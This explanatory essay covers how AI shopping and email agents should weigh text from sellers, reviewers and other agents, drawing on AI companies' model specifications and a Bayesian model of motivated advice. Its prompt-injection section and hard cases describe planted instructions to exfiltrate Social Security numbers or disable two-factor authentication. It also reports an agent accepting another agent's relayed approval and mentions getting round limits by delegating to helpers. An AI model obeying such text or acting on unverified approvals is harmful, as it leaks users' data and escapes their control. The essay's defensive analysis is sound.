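# How AI agents acting for a user should model the intentions of third-party authors

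## Principals, third-party authors and what it means to model an intention

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks for someone. A chatbot answers questions and drafts text, and an agent can also open web pages, fill in forms, send email and pay for goods. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help its user word the reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer on its own. Meta launched Muse, the agent in Ortutay's report, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and advertises that it can shop and negotiate for its user.

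An agent buying a laptop for a user reads product listings, reviews and messages from sellers. The people who wrote these do not work for the user, and many of them want the reader to do something, usually to buy. A human assistant would consider what each writer wanted and believe some more than others. Whether and how an AI agent should do the same depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

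So far people use AI much more to choose goods than to buy them. Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders between November 26 and 30, 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders that an agent itself placed and leaves out shoppers who clicked through from a chatbot. Its data cover only its own merchants, and the multiple is so high largely because agents placed almost no orders in the 2025 season. The purchases are not all trivial, since the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for people buying directly.

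*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, covers a survey of 7,675 people which found that 8% of US adults used agentic AI. The evidence here on email is one columnist's experience. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes handing his inbox over to agents and expects "my AI agent didn't flag this" to become a common excuse.

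### One request, many authors

Suppose a user who runs a small office asks her agent to buy 20 refurbished laptops. Each is worth $520 to her, so she would rather go without than pay more. The agent finds a listing in which a dealer promises that every battery holds at least 80% of its original capacity. It also finds a review page where earlier customers describe the dealer's machines. It writes to the dealer and gets two emails back. In one, the dealer mentions that a school has asked about the same batch and wants an answer by Friday. In the other, the dealer asks the agent for the user's maximum budget "so that we can process the order".

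A human assistant gets the boss's request in person and the dealer's letter in an envelope with the dealer's name on it, but an agent gets both in a single list of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls this list a "conversation", and each message in it has a label for its source. To read a web page, the agent calls a tool, which is a separate program that fetches the page. The software then adds the page's text to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the whole list. After an hour of shopping, the user's one-line request may be followed by many thousands of words by people she has never met. The software converts every message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it, so the model receives her request and the dealer's text in the same form.

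The labels help, but a "tool" label shows only that a program returned the text, not who wrote it or why. On a single product page, the dealer may have written the description, the marketplace may have added a "top seller" badge, and customers may have written the reviews, yet all three arrive under the same label. Text under the user's label may not be her own either, since she can paste the dealer's email into her message. The agent therefore has to work out who wrote what from the content and the setting.

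Agents increasingly read such mixed pages directly. Some buy through a commerce protocol, in which the store gives the agent a checkout made for software. Others use the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would. According to Forter, ordinary pages accounted for 15% of agent orders in the week of September 7, 2026 and 80% in the week of November 23. According to Semafor's *the tech behind agentic commerce*, sellers are reconfiguring their businesses for buyers that read product descriptions instead of looking at photos. So sellers may now intend even a plain product description for an AI agent.

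### Who is a principal and who is not

A principal is a party whose instructions the agent should follow, such as the user or the company that deployed the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with developers in place of operators.

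A third-party author is anyone who is not a principal but whose text the agent reads. In the laptop case, the dealer, the reviewers and the marketplace are all third-party authors. A counterparty is a third-party author on the other side of a deal with the user, which here is only the dealer. The dealer's interests are directly opposed to the user's on price, because each extra dollar per laptop moves $20 from her to the dealer over the whole order. A reviewer usually gains nothing when she pays more.

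An agent still shouldn't treat outsiders badly. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from the larger group whose interests it should consider. In a negotiation, for example, they want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

Some parties are harder to classify. Suppose a colleague of the user's joins the email thread and writes "make it 25". He is on her side and may well know something she has forgotten. But the agent works for the user, and unless she or the deploying company has told it to take the colleague's instructions, he is a third-party author with good intentions, so it makes sense for the agent to ask her. Askell and colleagues similarly say that whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they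 are. Even an Anthropic employee who writes the set-up instructions for a Claude product counts as an operator. By the same reasoning, the colleague would become a principal if he gave the agent its task himself.

A platform can be either a third-party author or a principal. If the user's own agent visits a marketplace, the marketplace is a third-party author of its rankings, badges and "only two left" notices. If the marketplace supplies the agent, it is a principal with something to sell. According to Walmart figures cited by Wahba, shoppers who used the company's AI assistant, Sparky, placed orders worth 35% more than the average. This does not necessarily mean that Sparky pushes people to spend, since keener shoppers may be more likely to use it, but it does explain why a retailer would want its own assistant. Companies that make general-purpose agents can also have a stake in what users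 buy. Built In's *AI Agents Want to Fill Your Cart. Are Retailers Ready?* reports that merchants paid OpenAI a "small fee" on purchases through Instant Checkout, a way of buying inside ChatGPT, although OpenAI described its product listings as unsponsored and based on relevance. OpenAI acknowledges that a user's goals may not align with a developer's. Both are principals, so treating third parties with more suspicion will not resolve a conflict between them.

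An agent can't infer a reviewer's motive from the role alone, and the same five lines of text may come from reviewers with different motives. Most reviewers are third-party authors with little to gain. But one paid by the dealer is, for practical purposes, acting for the dealer, and one who sells rival laptops has a reason to be harsh.

The dealer may well have an AI agent answering the email. Askell and colleagues class such an agent as a non-principal, and add that it could be another copy of Claude negotiating for a different person, so a shared model does not make it an ally. Its messages have no human author in the usual sense, but somebody deployed it to obtain something, and the user's agent should estimate that party's aims. An agent may also launch helpers of its own, for instance to read 400 reviews and summarise them. The agent is the helpers' principal, so they should follow its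 instructions, but it should treat what they send back only as information. In the laptop case, a summary could carry the dealer's phrasing, including requests, into what the main agent reads.

### What an intention model contains

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what another party believes, wants and intends. Applying that ability to a particular author produces an intention model, which is an estimate of what the author wants and knows, and of what the author gains if the reader acts on the text.

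The agent might estimate that the dealer wants to sell the batch at a good price, and perhaps to keep a customer who will need more machines in two years. If the workshop tested the batteries, the dealer knows more about them than anyone else. The dealer is closer to a sale if the agent believes the 80% promise. A reviewer may instead want to help other buyers or complain about a late delivery. She has used one of the dealer's earlier laptops for two weeks and knows nothing about the 20 now on offer. She gains nothing from the sale unless someone paid her.

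The dealer may mislead the agent out of self-interest, and the reviewer out of ignorance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They take it from psychology, where researchers separate vigilance about a source's competence from vigilance about its motives. Psychologists have mostly studied vigilance about competence. For an agent that shops or negotiates, motives matter at least as much, because the people who know most about a product are often the ones selling it.

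The agent cannot observe any of these things directly, so an intention model is a set of possibilities with rough odds. The dealer may have tested every battery and reported the result, the workshop may have tested five and assumed the rest, or someone may have copied the sentence from last year's listing. Only some of these possibilities involve bad faith, and none requires the agent to judge the dealer's character.

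How an agent should interpret a text depends largely on whom the author was writing for. Wu and colleagues distinguish information that someone communicates deliberately to influence a listener, such as an online promotion for a company's stock, from information that an observer finds incidentally, such as a diary entry. The agent might find a repair log that the workshop kept for its own technicians, with a note that three batteries had swollen and a technician replaced them. The technician had no buyer in mind. If the dealer puts the same fact in an email, it may be just as true, but the dealer has chosen to include it, perhaps to look candid. Speakers choose their words based on what they expect listeners to infer, and listeners try to infer why speakers chose those words. A seller who writes for AI agents already chooses words this way, based on a guess about how such agents read.

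Estimating what third parties intend differs from working out what the user wants, which agents also find hard. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping challenges in which a customer did not state all her requirements at the start. The models had to uncover the rest in conversation and buy nothing if nothing suited, but they could pass without ever doubting what a seller told them. They passed 57.2% of the runs overall, with the best models at 82.2% and the worst at 28.9%.

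### Three questions to ask of any text

An agent can ask three questions about any passage it reads: whether the passage has the authority to direct the agent, whether it is true, and why its author wrote it. People confuse these questions partly because a single email can raise all three.

The dealer's request for the user's maximum budget doesn't oblige the agent to answer, however official its wording, because the dealer is not a principal and has no authority over the agent. The agent may still do some of what the dealer asks when this serves the user's goals. For example, it may give a delivery address because she wants her laptops delivered.

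The agent judges whether the battery promise is true from evidence such as a test report, the warranty terms or the experience of earlier customers. It judges a principal's factual claims the same way. If the user believes that a certain model has 16 gigabytes of memory and the manufacturer lists 8, the agent should tell her so, even though it is bound by her instructions.

The agent should consider the dealer's motive for mentioning that a school wants the same batch and for attaching a Friday deadline. The school may be real, but a buyer in a hurry compares fewer offers. Even if the agent never learns whether the school exists, it can treat the deadline as part of a sales effort and keep comparing offers.

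An author's motive can affect how far an agent should trust a claim, but it doesn't affect whether the author has authority to give instructions. An assertion that profits its author is weaker evidence when nobody can check it. The colleague who wants 25 laptops means well but still cannot enlarge the order. Accuracy doesn't give an author authority either, so a seller's demand does not become an instruction because the rest of the email is accurate. An agent that confuses motive, truth and authority may obey a stranger because he is friendly, or reject a sound battery report because a salesman sent it.

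It is harder to decide how much weight the answer about motive should carry. The agent could ignore the source and judge the battery promise by its plausibility and its fit with other facts. It could give no weight to any third-party claim it cannot check. Or it could infer motives and discount claims accordingly. It might then believe the dealer about a delivery date, where a falsehood would soon come out, more readily than about a rival buyer. Wu and colleagues, drawing on research into how people learn from one another, reject both blind trust and complete dismissal, but the case for inferring motives also depends on how well an agent can do it.

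## Requests in third-party text: information or instruction?

When the dealer asks for the user's maximum budget, the agent learns only that the dealer wants the figure, probably to help set a price. If the user had asked the agent to send the dealer her budget, her request alone would have been a reason to do it, even if the agent thought it was a bad idea and told her so first.

This is the difference between authority and evidence. An instruction has authority when the agent should follow it because of who gave it. A text is evidence when it changes what the agent believes, and it can affect the agent's actions only through those beliefs. Evidence also comes in degrees, so the agent can be 70% confident in the battery promise, whereas it is either bound by the dealer's request or not.

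### Why a text cannot authorise itself

The argument for treating outsiders' requests as information has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent should follow an instruction as an instruction only if it comes from a principal, or if a principal has told the agent to follow it.
2. A text cannot make itself a principal's instruction. That depends on where the text came from and on what the principal has asked for. If the text claims to have authority, the agent has one more claim to check.
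3. So a request in third-party text is a fact about what its author wants, and the agent should decide what to do about it in light of its principals' instructions and goals.

Agents can have reasons to act that don't come from instructions, which is compatible with the argument that third parties can't give them orders. Suppose an agent writes to the wrong address and a stranger replies, "please stop emailing me". The agent should stop, even though the user never told it to, because the stranger has an interest in being left alone. That interest would matter just as much if the agent had learned of it some other way.

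Another objection is that the agent receives the user's instructions as text too, so why should it follow hers and not the dealer's? The difference is in how the text arrives. OpenAI (2025) specifies that the application, not the model, sets the source label on each message. If the dealer types "this message is from the user", the sentence still reaches the agent under a tool label. The user's authority therefore rests on something outside her words, such as having signed in to her account. If someone steals her password, the label will be wrong and won't protect her.

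The end of the first premise is the hardest part to apply, because principals often authorise things without saying so. A user who asks an agent to fill in a supplier's order form has told it to follow the instructions on the form, within limits she hasn't stated. The agent has to work out how much she has authorised, and most of the hard cases below depend on that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

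OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into levels of authority. The highest is "root", which is reserved for the Spec itself, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then developers, then users, then guidelines that anyone above can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and any quoted text or images, whoever sent them.

The model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, look like mistakes, or have been replaced by a later message at the same level. Text with no authority becomes a candidate only if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

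OpenAI says the model should "ignore" such text, but this only means ignoring it as a source of instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to her team. The article ends with a postscript containing a request for the reader to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward the results to an outside address. The model should write the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether she meant it, which it couldn't do if it had disregarded the postscript completely.

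Because the user pasted the article without quotation marks, the postscript would normally have the same authority as her own instructions. OpenAI has a separate rule for this: when it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything potentially harmful.

OpenAI also wants the model to refuse directions in lower-level text about how to apply higher-level instructions, whether they come as commands, moral appeals or logical arguments. Suppose the dealer writes that the user "would obviously want" the agent to share her budget because this would speed up the order. The agent can consider whether the order really would arrive sooner, which may matter to her, but it should not let the dealer tell it what her instructions mean.

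OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for this ranking, "fundamentally unchanged". But the list of risks now separates manipulation by third parties from harmful requests by users and developers, where it previously had a single entry for harmful instructions. The ranking now belongs to a section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This placement fits the argument above that outsiders lack authority because the agent is there to carry out someone else's intentions.

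The new version also has several pages on context, which includes files, memories and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, reports that a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. It quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the spec is a better guide to what OpenAI wants than to how its agents behave.

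Anthropic's position is close to OpenAI's. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions from non-principals as information, not directives, whether they come from other people, other AI agents, documents, search results or tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when working out what its principals would want.

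The companies differ more in method. OpenAI gives its models a ranking to apply, whereas Askell and colleagues mostly describe considerations to weigh. They hope Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rules it needs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also stresses good judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz still reads the Spec as a set of rules of action, and thinks its contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

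If an agent decides case by case whether to obey third-party text, an outsider can try to argue it into complying, and a dealer may be persuasive. A fixed rule avoids this, but a rule that relies on labels fails when the labels are wrong, as with the pasted article, and OpenAI then relies on the model's judgement too. A sensible approach is to have a fixed rule about whether outsiders can give orders, and to let the agent judge how to use the information in their requests.

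### Hard cases

When a user tells an agent to "do whatever Dana asks in her email," the user delegates authority to Dana, the office manager. Her requests then count as instructions, but only within what the user had in mind. If the email is about laptops and also asks for the payroll files, the agent should check with the user. If Dana has forwarded a message from the dealer below her own, that authority doesn't extend to the dealer's requests.

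In one OpenAI example of delegation going wrong, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should stop and ask her to confirm. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the 2026 version have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same is true of this older example, since an instruction to turn off a security check would look suspicious anywhere.

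A harder case would be Dana asking the agent by email to use a different dealer who charges $30 more per laptop. That adds $600 to the order, but it is within the task and Dana may have a good reason. If the price is still below the user's $520 limit, the agent should probably do as Dana asks and tell the user about the difference. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it, so a user can ask for fewer such checks.

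Suppose a user has asked her agent to keep her calendar up to date, and a colleague emails, "I've moved Thursday's meeting to three." If he organises the meeting, his email is good evidence that it now starts at three. The agent changes the entry because the user wants an accurate calendar, not because the colleague has authority over it. If he is only attending and asks whether three would suit everyone, he is proposing a change, and the user should decide.

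The agent need not verify the new time, because a wrong calendar entry is easy to correct. How much checking a report needs depends on how much harm a false one could do. A supplier's email announcing new bank details also reports a change the agent could record, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. KIberblick describes an example from the 2026 Spec in which an agent normally pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

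Suppose an online shop posts a notice that AI agents may not place orders. The shop is not a principal, but it decides how others may use its site, much as it decides its opening hours. The agent should treat the notice as a fact about what the shop allows. It also has good reasons to comply, since the shop might cancel the order or close the user's account, and the user probably doesn't want an agent breaking a shop's terms in her name. The agent can tell the user about the rule and let her place the order herself.

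Now suppose the notice also requires agents to show their users the shop's own brand first. The shop doesn't get to decide what an agent tells the person it works for. Both rules are on the same page and in the same commanding tone, so the agent has to ask whether the shop has the authority to make each one.

An agent receives an email from an unfamiliar address, signed with the user's name. The sender says she is locked out of her account and asks the agent to buy 25 laptops today and pay a new supplier. The user may have written it, but the agent can't tell from the signature, so it should ask her in the conversation where the application identifies her. Askell and colleagues advise scepticism towards appeals to urgency or special authority, and this email contains both.

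They also want Claude to give more scrutiny to requests that loosen its behaviour than to requests to be careful. So if the sender at the unfamiliar address had asked the agent to hold off on paying, the agent could reasonably wait a short time while it checked. It should not cancel the order, though, because a rival buyer could have sent the email to get the batch.

A seller's honest request for a delivery address is the easiest of these requests to grant, because the user wants her laptops delivered. The agent should reveal only what the dealer needs for delivery, which includes the office address but not the user's home address or the hours when nobody is in. KIberblick reports that the 2026 Spec requires "contextual integrity", which means that information suitable for a private reply to the user may not belong in an email to someone else. The agent should decline the dealer's request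 for her maximum budget for the same reason. The order can go through without it, and the dealer could use it to raise the price.

### Approval that comes through another agent

An AI agent can easily mistake information for authority when the author is another agent working on the same task. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent treated another agent's message as authorisation. Such a message can at most be evidence that someone with the power to approve an action has done so. Even a sender with no intent to deceive may have misread an earlier exchange or guessed.

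Askell and colleagues write that when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check it against other information when the consequences are serious. They add that authority cannot expand as it passes down a chain of agents. In the laptop case, a helper reading reviews might report, "the user has approved 25 machines". The main agent can look for that approval in its own conversation with the user and, if it isn't there, ask her.

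The 2026 Model Spec addresses the reverse problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly. An agent with a spending limit therefore can't have a helper place the part of an order that exceeds the limit.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone deliberately exploits this confusion by placing text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to language models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. The models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by its source. The labels and rankings described above are attempts to train them to do this.

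How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Willison warns in particular about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads its user's email, browses shops and writes to sellers has all three. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites a real example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without the user doing anything.

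In June 2025 Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey an instruction planted in a page it was summarising. Models have since become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models scored too high on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to search for weaknesses automatically.

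Cross gives OpenAI's October 7, 2026 robustness figures for its model GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through something the model reads. The lower score is more relevant to shopping and email, where nearly all third-party text arrives indirectly.

If 97.13% is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker with 24 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a text once will often resist it again. Most pages contain no attack at all, and a company can add safeguards outside the model, such as requiring the user's approval for payments. But test scores depend on how good the test attacks are,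 and a real attacker may find better ones. This level of resistance makes injection a rare failure for most users, but it is not enough on its own to protect an agent with access to a bank account.

An agent that never obeyed instructions in third-party text could still be influenced by it. A filter that removed every command from the dealer's emails would delete the request for the user's budget, along with useful sentences such as "return faulty machines within 14 days". It would keep the 80% battery promise and the claim that a school wants the same batch, because these are statements. The dealer could still win the sale by choosing which facts to mention, or by making some up. Rules about who may give orders can't prevent this, so the agent also has to decide how far to believe the author.

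## Knowledge, incentives and goodwill: how far to discount a recommendation

Suppose the dealer writes to the agent, "For an office like yours, I'd take the 14-inch." The agent doesn't have to obey, but this may be good advice, because the dealer's workshop has handled hundreds of these laptops and the agent has never seen one. However, the dealer may also earn more on the 14-inch than on anything else in stock.

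People face this problem whenever they take advice. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes the mental abilities that protect people from misinformation. It compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still watch where they are going, and pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and people can trust each other partly because they are vigilant.

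### Competence and goodwill

Sperber and colleagues also separate competence from motives, and call an informant benevolent if she intends to share what she knows. A person can be competent and benevolent on one topic but not on another. Their example is a friend you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The dealer may likewise be a good source about which laptops break, but a poor one about which to buy from him.

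"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) treats speakers' interests as a bigger problem than their competence. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so if everyone were honest, we would usually benefit from believing them. But a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a false statement may do that just as well as a true one.

Considering an author's interests is probably more useful to an agent than looking for signs of lying. In the research that Sperber and colleagues review, people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. An agent reading an email can't see the author's face or hear their voice, but it can often work out what the author stands to gain.

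The agent can also check the content of what the dealer says. It should doubt a claim that a five-year-old battery holds 100% of its original capacity, whoever makes it. A recommendation such as "I'd take the 14-inch" is harder to check because it depends on the dealer's judgement. The agent then needs a way to turn its beliefs about the dealer into a degree of belief in the advice.

### A formal model of motivated advice

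*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) builds on the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener interprets a sentence by asking why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. A dog owner says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal" because the second sentence would also be true of an elephant. Most work in this framework assumes that speakers want to help, while models of deception usually assume that they want to mislead. Oktar and colleagues allow for any motive between the two.

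The formal model has three steps. The first describes what the speaker wants. Let *a* be an action the listener could take, such as buying the 14-inch. R_L(a) is what that action is worth to the listener, and R_S(a) is what it is worth to the speaker. In the laptop case the agent does the listening, but R_L is the value to the user. The speaker tries to achieve a weighted average of the two, which Oktar and colleagues call the joint reward:

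R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about his own reward, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's.

The second step describes what the speaker says. Each possible utterance *u* gets a score, which is the joint reward the speaker can expect after saying it:

U(u) = Σ_a π(a | u) · R_joint(a)

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and Σ_a means a sum over all the actions. To estimate it, the speaker imagines a "literal" listener who believes whatever she hears. He then chooses among the utterances with these probabilities:

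P(u) = exp[β · U(u)] / Σ_u′ exp[β · U(u′)]

The denominator adds up the same quantity for every utterance *u′* the speaker could have chosen. This rule, called a softmax, favours utterances with higher scores, and β controls how strongly. When β is 0, the speaker picks at random, and when β is very large, he almost always picks the utterance with the highest score.

In the third step, the real listener, who is not naive, works backwards from the utterance by Bayes' rule:

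P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) · P(R_L) · P(R_S) · P(λ)

The left side is what the listener should believe about her own reward after hearing *u*. The first term on the right is the speaker's choice rule from the second step. The other three are the listener's beliefs, before hearing anything, about her own reward, the speaker's reward and his benevolence. The sum runs over the possible values of R_S and λ, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

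Working backwards like this produces an effect called explaining away. Oktar and colleagues illustrate it with water on a window. Rain would explain the water, but so would a lawn sprinkler, so anyone who notices that the sprinkler is on has less reason to think it is raining, even if the sprinkler comes on at random. Similarly, a dealer might recommend a laptop because it suits the user or because he earns a commission on it. When the agent learns of the commission, the recommendation becomes weaker evidence that the laptop suits the user, even though the commission doesn't change the laptop.

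### The dealer's recommendation in numbers

In this example, the 14-inch laptop is worth 1 to the user if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 before the recommendation. The alternative, a 15-inch laptop, is worth 0.5 to her and earns the dealer nothing. A commission of 1 on the 14-inch would be worth as much to the dealer as a suitable laptop is to the user. β is 4, and the dealer expects her to buy whatever he recommends.

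For a fairly selfish dealer (λ = 0.2) who earns the commission, recommending the 14-inch scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 if it suits the user, and recommending the 15-inch scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With only two options, the softmax depends on the difference between the scores, which is 0.9, so the dealer recommends the 14-inch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4 × 0.9)), or 97.3%. If the 14-inch doesn't suit the user, the difference is 0.7 and the probability is 94.3%. Since the two cases were equally likely at the start, the probability that the 14-inch suits the user after the recommendation is 0.973/(0.973 + 0.943), or 0.51.

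The same calculation for four kinds of dealer gives:

| Benevolence (λ) | Commission | Chance he recommends it if it suits her | Chance he recommends it if it doesn't | Probability that it suits her, given the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 97.3% | 94.3% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | none | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 91.7% | 31.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | none | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.83 |

The selfish dealer with a commission would recommend the 14-inch almost regardless of the facts, so the agent learns almost nothing from his recommendation. The commission reduces what either dealer's recommendation adds to the agent's starting belief by about nine percentage points. That is about nine-tenths of the increase for the selfish dealer, whose advice was worth little even without a commission, and about a quarter for the benevolent dealer.

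I expect the second row to surprise many readers. With no commission, the dealer has no reason to mislead anyone, yet his advice raises the probability only to 0.60, because he doesn't care much either way and so may not think hard about what he recommends. In this example, a benevolent dealer with a commission is a better source than an indifferent one without.

When the dealer recommends the 14-inch, the probability that it suits the user never falls below 0.5, so the agent should ignore the selfish dealer's advice rather than do the opposite. At 0.51, the 14-inch is about as likely to suit the user as the alternative, and the agent can decide on other grounds, such as the price or an independent test. Advice against the dealer's interest is more informative. If the selfish dealer with a commission recommends the 15-inch, the probability that the 14-inch suits the user falls from 0.5 to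 0.32.

The figures depend on β, which is unknown for a real dealer. At β = 10, the value Oktar and colleagues use in their simulations, the last column becomes 0.50, 0.73, 0.89 and 0.98. The order stays the same, so an agent can rely on the ranking more than on the numbers.

### Do people discount advice this way?

Oktar and colleagues first tested the idea on 77 people, who read about someone recommending a credit card. The same three researchers then ran two larger experiments with US adults recruited online, reported in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025).

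The first had 626 participants, each of whom considered a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For all 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Afterwards they rated how much each person cared about them and how good each bonus would be to get. The researchers used these ratings as estimates of λ and R_S.

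People trusted advice more when it came from someone who cared about them, and less when the bonus was large. The bonus mattered less when the adviser was close to them. Across the 16 combinations, average ratings correlated with the formal model's predictions at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for prescriptions (1 would be a perfect match). Individual participants' ratings followed the predictions less closely, with an average correlation of .60.

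These impressive correlations don't show that people reason as the formal model describes. In the first experiment, a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did about as well, explaining 31.9% of the variation in people's answers compared with 31.7% for the formal model. The formal model did better at predicting how the effect of a bonus differs between a stranger and a friend.

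The second experiment separated the simple rule from the formal model by having the adviser and the listener benefit together. Its 555 participants considered the same three decisions with these new incentives. The adviser and the listener split the referral bonus equally. Houses whose owners had to sell urgently brought the estate agent a high commission and the buyer a steep discount. Drug company payments to a doctor depended on the doctor's past success in treating patients. The simple rule still predicts that a larger incentive lowers trust, while the formal model predicts that it raises trust.

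Trust rose, as the formal model predicted. The model's predictions correlated at .96 with average ratings in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were negative, at −.59, −.21 and −.49. Adding the incentive instead of subtracting it would fix the simple rule here, but the rule would then fail in the first experiment. Oktar and colleagues accept that people might switch between two simple rules depending on the situation, but point out that this would work only to the extent that it gave the same answers as their model.

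However, the participants had a lot of help that an agent reading a sales email doesn't get. The researchers explained twice that the two sides' rewards went together, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this.

The experiments also don't show that people discount advice by the right amount. The credit card was imaginary and had no correct rating, so a high correlation means only that ratings rose and fell as the model predicted. People could discount every recommendation by half as much as they should, and the correlation would still be high. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and they had trouble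 reasoning about clues that were random or deliberately misleading.

The human evidence supports the direction of the adjustments more than their size. An agent shouldn't simply copy people, and a formal standard is useful partly because people fall short of it. Wu and colleagues have used this one to test language models.

### Shared and opposed payoffs

The numbers for the laptop are based on the assumption that the dealer's commission is unrelated to whether the 14-inch suits the user, but the two are often related. A manufacturer might pay a bonus only if the customer keeps the laptop for a year, in which case the dealer and the user both gain from a good match. Or it might pay extra to clear a laptop that is selling poorly, in which case a large commission would suggest a poor match.

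Oktar and colleagues represent this with a number ρ between −1 and 1. Zero means that the two rewards are independent, 1 that they always go together, and −1 that they are always opposed. If *x* is the speaker's reward, from 0 to 1, and ρ is not negative, the probability that the option is good for the listener is:

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) · 0.5 + ρ · x

For negative ρ, the formula uses the size of ρ without its sign and replaces *x* with 1 − *x*.

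With ρ = 0.5, a commission of 1 raises the probability that the 14-inch suits the user to 0.75 before the dealer recommends anything. If the selfish dealer then recommends it, the probability rises to 0.76. With no commission, the probability starts at 0.25 and his recommendation raises it to 0.33. So the commission that made his advice nearly worthless in the independent case now makes it much more likely that the laptop suits the user.

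Nearly all of that improvement comes from how the commission works, and only one percentage point comes from the dealer's words. He is as selfish as before. The agent should therefore try to learn what he is paid for. A selfish dealer would want the agent to believe "I only get paid if you're happy" even if it were false, so the manufacturer's published bonus terms would be much better evidence.

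At ρ = −0.5 the figures reverse. If the dealer recommends the 14-inch, the probability that it suits the user is 0.26 when he earns a commission on it and 0.82 when he doesn't, so the agent should lean against a laptop that carries a commission. People may sometimes assume that payoffs are opposed without being told. In the 2024 study, ratings of the stranger's credit card fell below the neutral midpoint, which a model with independent payoffs can't explain.

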